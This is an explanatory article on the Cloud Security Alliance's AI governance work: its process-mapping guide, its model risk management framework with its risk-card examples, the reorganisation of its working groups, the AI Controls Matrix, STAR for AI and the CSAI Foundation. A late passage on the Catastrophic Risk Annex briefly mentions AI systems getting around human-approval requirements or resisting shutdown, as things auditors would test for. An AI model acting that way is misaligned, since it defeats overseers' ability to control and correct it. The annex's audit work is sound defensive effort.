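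*Dynamic Process Landscape: A Strategic Guide to Successful AI Implementation* is the paper on dynamic processes mentioned in Spleiss's biography. The CSA released it on 2 June 2025 and updated it on 16 July. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Dynamic Process Landscape* (2025) page confirms that it came from the governance group and lists Spleiss and four other people without separating authors from reviewers.

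The paper claims that AI adoption in business and manufacturing fails at least twice as often as it succeeds, though the CSA's summary gives no source for this figure. It attributes these failures to companies adding AI to rigid, outdated processes that they do not understand well enough. It recommends a flexible map of the company's processes, which managers can rearrange as data and needs change.

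An insurer using the method would first map how a claim moves from the customer's report to payment, including who makes each decision, what data they use, and which steps depend on others. The insurer would then use AI only for steps where it adds value, perhaps reading repair bills. Staff would check the AI's work at set points, a tamper-proof log would record its decisions, and unusual claims would go to a person.

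Help Net Security's *How to build AI into your business without breaking compliance* describes three ways to introduce such a system. A new business can build its processes around it from the start. A hospital or bank can run the new process in isolation alongside the old one until it is shown to work. Other companies can wait until a change, such as a new regulation, is under way and begin with the area it affects.

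Before any of this, a company should be able to say whether it understands its workflows, whether it manages its data well, and whether people check the AI's work and can explain and reverse its decisions. The company also has to set performance indicators and success criteria before the AI goes into production. These provide some of the pass marks missing from the audit paper, although each company sets its own.

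Spleiss told Help Net Security that a company is ready only if its leaders and the business fully support the change. She warned that a version added on without proper standards "might collapse under its own complexity". She also said regulated industries are legally required to test in a sandbox, an environment separate from live operations. The article doesn't cite a law requiring this, and the requirement probably varies by industry and country.

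The Cloud Security Alliance has recommended the paper to companies preparing to use AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. No company appears to have published results from before and after adopting the method, so there is no evidence yet that it makes AI projects fail less often.

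## Model risk, the other AI groups and the reorganisation, 2024 to 2026

The Cloud Security Alliance released its *AI Model Risk Management Framework* on 23 July 2024, eleven weeks after *Principles to Practice*. Schwenger was again a lead author, this time for a different group, Technology and Risk, whose co-chairs were Chris Kirschke and Mark Yanalitis. The paper's Chinese edition lists Schwenger and Vani Mittal as lead authors, along with four other contributors. As with the paper on AI law, the credits do not show who wrote which passage.

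### Four tools for one model

Model risk management is a banking term for finding, assessing and reducing the harm that a faulty or misused model can do. The framework applies this practice to AI, and some of the faults it covers lie outside the model. For example, a lender may build a sound credit-scoring model but connect it wrongly to its loan software and unfairly refuse people loans. A model that predicts which customers will leave may work well until a pandemic changes how people shop.

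A company should therefore list all its models, including those it bought, and make someone responsible for each. It also needs a formal approval step before a model goes live, monitoring afterwards, and a way to return to an earlier version. Most of the paper is about four tools that build on each other:

1. A model card gives the model's purpose, training data, performance and limits. The authors recommend adding its accuracy under simulated attacks.
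2. A data sheet describes where the training data came from, how the developers processed it, and what may be missing or skewed.
3. Risk cards draw on the first two documents. Each describes one possible harm, with its impact, severity, likelihood and remedies.
4. In scenario planning, a team of developers, lawyers, risk specialists and users takes the risk cards and works out how each harm could happen. The team can also run the model to see what it does.

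The team then uses the results to update the risk card with the inputs that caused harm, revise the model card and data sheet, and tell the developers what to change.

One of the paper's examples is a risk card for stereotyping by a model that assesses engineers' CVs. A user asks what successful candidates have in common and gets the answer that most are male Indian nationals who graduated between 2005 and 2015. Because the card includes both the question and the bad answer, anyone can repeat the test later. The paper proposes removing signs of sex, age and nationality from the CVs used for training. It does not repeat the question after this change, although that would be the obvious way to check it. A CV can also reveal these things indirectly, for example through the name of a university.

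The data sheet is the least clear of the four tools. The overview describes it as a record of a dataset, but a later chapter calls it "an in-depth technical description of an ML model" and adds the model's architecture and training settings, much of which overlaps with the model card. A company using the framework should decide which document holds which facts, or it may end up with two conflicting accounts of the same model.

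### The retailer's biased marketing model

The paper's most detailed example of a remedy involves a retailer that used a model to write marketing and social media content. According to the risk card, the model might produce biased content because of its training data, which could promote discrimination and harm the company's reputation. The data team made this risk a priority because its potential impact was high.

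The team looked at which groups of people the data represented, where the data came from and how the model arrived at its outputs. It also discussed ways to measure fairness. The company then made three changes:

- It rebalanced the training data and removed sensitive details that it did not need.
- It added fairness constraints to the training process, which penalised the model for biased outputs.
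- It added filters to check the finished text, using fact-checking tools and sentiment analysis, which estimates whether a text's tone is positive or negative.

Rebalancing means using more examples from under-represented groups or fewer from the others. Suppose the retailer's archive has 9,000 power-tool adverts written for men and 1,000 written for women. It could use each advert for women nine times, but the model may then learn to copy those adverts too closely. Or it could keep only 1,000 of the adverts for men, which would discard 80% of its data. The company in the paper was also exploring synthetic examples, which might avoid both problems but could introduce new biases.

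The retailer also had a contingency plan. Human reviewers would correct biased content, an incident procedure could lead to retraining, and staff had agreed on how to tell each other about problems.

The paper does not name the retailer or report how biased the model was before and after the changes, so the example cannot show that the changes worked. The filters look poorly suited to the problem, because an advert that assumes only men buy power tools can be cheerful and contain no factual errors, so neither filter would necessarily flag it. Removing sensitive details may not help much either. The developers of the healthcare algorithm described in *AI Resilience* had left out race, but healthcare costs reintroduced the bias.

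### Old cards and rough ratings

The framework describes many of its own limits. A model card becomes outdated when the model changes. It is only as good as the information people put in it, and developers may neglect it unless managers insist. Model cards have no standard format, which makes models from different suppliers hard to compare.

The proposed answer is to give each card an owner, review it regularly and automate as much as possible. A company can also limit the number of cards, for example by requiring them only for models that more than 100 people use or that are in testing or production. Automation should work well for figures such as accuracy, but it is less suited to judging whom a model might harm, the part of a card that matters most for the next step.

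Risk cards have a different weakness, which the paper calls "inadequate quantification". A card may rate a risk as high, medium or low, but two high risks can differ greatly in cost. The paper points to Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a method that expresses risk in money. In the simplest form of FAIR, a company multiplies how often it expects a loss by the size of the loss.

Suppose the retailer expects four biased adverts a year, each costing $50,000 in complaints and corrections, and one lawsuit every ten years, costing $5 million. On average, the adverts would cost $200,000 a year and the lawsuit $500,000, so the retailer should address the lawsuit risk first, even though lawsuits are much rarer. These figures are invented, and a real retailer would also have to guess, especially about the lawsuit. The paper recommends asking experts for a qualitative judgement, because rare,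 severe events are hard to quantify. Scenario planning also takes a lot of time, and a team can only plan for problems its members can imagine.

The paper's longest example is Socially Savvy, an illustrative model that scores social media posts so that human moderators can check the suspicious ones. Its three risk cards each describe a high-impact risk. The model may mistake satire for misinformation or fail to recognise new kinds of hate speech, and both risks have a high likelihood. The third risk, bias in the training data, has a medium likelihood.

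Yet the paper's one negative scenario is about biased data. Its remedies include an audit of the data and human review of every post the model flags. Reviewers could clear satire the model wrongly flagged, but they would never see new hate speech it missed. A company following the paper's method would have written a scenario for that risk first.

### Research and banking sources

The framework's main contribution is to combine existing tools into one procedure. The Chinese edition's references include *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, a 2018 research paper, and *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023) by Derczynski and colleagues. The framework also uses Weidinger's classification of language-model risks, whose six categories include discrimination, misinformation and malicious use.

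The banking sources are thinner. The list includes web pages on model risk by the accounting and consulting firms PwC and EY, but no guidance from a bank regulator. The governance group's *AI Resilience* does mention the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on model risk. A reader who wants to know what banks are required to do would need to look beyond the framework.

### How the groups' papers fit together

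The framework leaves law and staffing to other groups' papers. It refers readers to *Principles to Practice* for legal and ethical requirements, and to the Organizational Responsibilities group's paper on core security responsibilities for staff roles. In the retailer's case, the framework would help the company find the bias, *Principles to Practice* would introduce the laws that might apply, and the responsibilities paper would help the company decide who does the work.

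This division of labour broadly follows the groups' original tasks, but volunteers could work in more than one group. Schwenger was a lead author for two groups and reviewed a paper from a third, Organizational Responsibilities.

The papers share authors but are inconsistent. An appendix to the framework describes ISO/IEC 42001 as a standard for preparing for and recovering from disruptive events. It is actually a standard for managing AI, as its title indicates and *Principles to Practice* explains. The appendix also calls NIST's AI Risk Management Framework a proposal still under development, although NIST had published it in January 2023. *Principles to Practice*, in turn, makes mistakes about the EU's AI Act.

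The Technology and Risk group planned to develop the framework further. Around the start of 2025, the group still had its own page, where the Cloud Security Alliance listed Kirschke and Yanalitis as co-chairs. Its members were then drafting a follow-up paper on model cards and data sheets.

### From four groups to one list of co-chairs

In November 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Safety Working Group* page described a single group covering AI security, governance, assurance, ethics and effects on society. The CSA had previously presented its AI work as that of four groups.

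The group's six co-chairs are Spleiss, Kirschke, Ken Huang, Roupe Sahans, Abdul Sattar and Dan Tisher. Schwenger, Stocker and Yanalitis are not among them. Two CSA analysts support the group. Ryan Gifford previously worked with the governance group, and Josh Buker with the Technology and Risk group. The three recent publications on its page cover a tool for attacking AI agents in tests, threats to the systems that companies use to build and run models, and the secure design of agents. These are technical security topics, closer to the old Technology and Risk group's work than to the governance group's.

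The other two original groups have also changed. By October 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) had marked the Organizational Responsibilities group as "currently inactive". By November 2026, the Controls group's old page showed the Compliance Automation Revolution Working Group, which works on automating compliance checks and has recently published guidelines for the AI Controls Matrix, among other documents. The page lists two CSA executives as the group's leaders and no volunteer co-chairs.

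What happened to the governance group is less clear. The Cloud Security Alliance gave it a separate page in April 2025, and the group released its paper on business processes that June. Its calls were scheduled until 30 October 2025, but this does not show that the group closed that day. The CSA does not appear to have announced a closure or a merger, or given a date for the change.

The new list of co-chairs includes people from several of the old groups, but this does not show that the CSA formally merged those groups, because the same people could have joined a new one. The CSA's biographies are also unreliable on current roles. Huang's still describes him as co-chair of the Organizational Responsibilities group, which the CSA lists as inactive.

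The CSA also has not publicly explained why Schwenger was not listed as a co-chair of the AI Safety Working Group in November 2026. She may still write or review CSA papers, since volunteers do not need to hold an office to do so.

### The AI Controls Matrix and STAR for AI

The CSA now pursues much of the governance agenda through the AI Controls Matrix. The first version, released in July 2025, has 243 control objectives in 18 areas and builds on an older matrix for cloud computing (Cloud Security Alliance, *AI Controls Matrix v1*, 2025). Version 1.1 followed in 2026 with 247 objectives. It includes a dedicated area for model security, according to Bregkou's *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (2026), written for the CSA.

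Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026) argues that the most important part of the release is the assessment, audit and mapping materials published with the additional controls. A company can use these materials to turn a general aim such as fairness into a control, explain how it meets the control and give an auditor something to check. The governance group's audit paper offered open questions but no comparable set of controls.

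Companies can publish the results through STAR for AI, the extension of the STAR registry to AI. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) launched it on 23 October 2025 with two levels. At Level 1, a company assesses itself with a questionnaire on how its AI service meets the matrix's controls, as the Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* page explains. Level 2 became available on 20 November, when the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) named Microsoft and Zendesk as the first organisations to achieve it.

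According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Submission Guide* (2026), a company submits a certificate for ISO/IEC 27001 (a standard for managing information security), ISO/IEC 42001, or both to obtain Level 2. Customers therefore get more than the company's own word. But both standards concern how an organisation manages security or AI, so a certificate does not prove that a particular model is accurate or fair. The retailer could hold one and still publish a biased advert.

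### The CSAI Foundation

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) launched the CSAI Foundation, a separate non-profit for AI security and safety, at the RSA Conference on 23 March 2026. It called the foundation "the next evolution" of the AI Safety Initiative. Jen Easterly, who had supported the initiative as head of CISA and was now chief executive of the company that runs the conference, welcomed the foundation. By November 2026, the initiative's old web address showed the Cloud Security Alliance's *CSAI Foundation* page, where one heading still used the initiative's name.

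The foundation focuses mainly on AI agents. It wants companies to be able to identify each agent, limit what it may do and monitor its behaviour while it runs. The Cloud Security Alliance's *CSAI Foundation Announces Key Milestones to Secure the Agentic Control Plane* (2026) reports that the foundation took over two existing specifications for this work in April 2026. One, contributed by the company Vanta, covers the security of agents' actions as they happen. The other applies zero trust to agents, so that a system keeps checking an agent even after giving it access.

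The foundation is also extending the AI Controls Matrix to catastrophic risks, including loss of human control over AI systems. This project, the Catastrophic Risk Annex, has funding from the philanthropic organisation Coefficient Giving. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Catastrophic Risk Annex* (2026), the project will identify relevant controls in the matrix, add new ones to fill gaps, and define the evidence and tests that an auditor needs. For example, an auditor might check whether an AI system can get around a requirement for human approval, or whether a shutdown mechanism works under pressure.

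The April plan had four phases, with the controls due by September 2026, test methods by December, pilot audits in the first half of 2027 and wider use by the end of that year. In August the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) described three phases instead: writing the controls, having experts test them, and running pilot audits. According to the CSAI Foundation's *Catastrophic Risk Annex* page, the writing may continue into 2027, but the completion date is still December 2027. The pilots will be the first real test of whether auditors can check such controls consistently.

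Two CSA executives, Daniele Catteddu and John Yeoh, lead the annex, and qualified outside experts can join the group that writes it. None of the CSA's announcements about the foundation or the annex mentions the governance group or its papers. The March announcement credits the AI Safety Initiative as a whole with more than 30 white papers and lists the AI Controls Matrix and STAR for AI among its achievements. It is unclear whether the governance group's papers influenced either.
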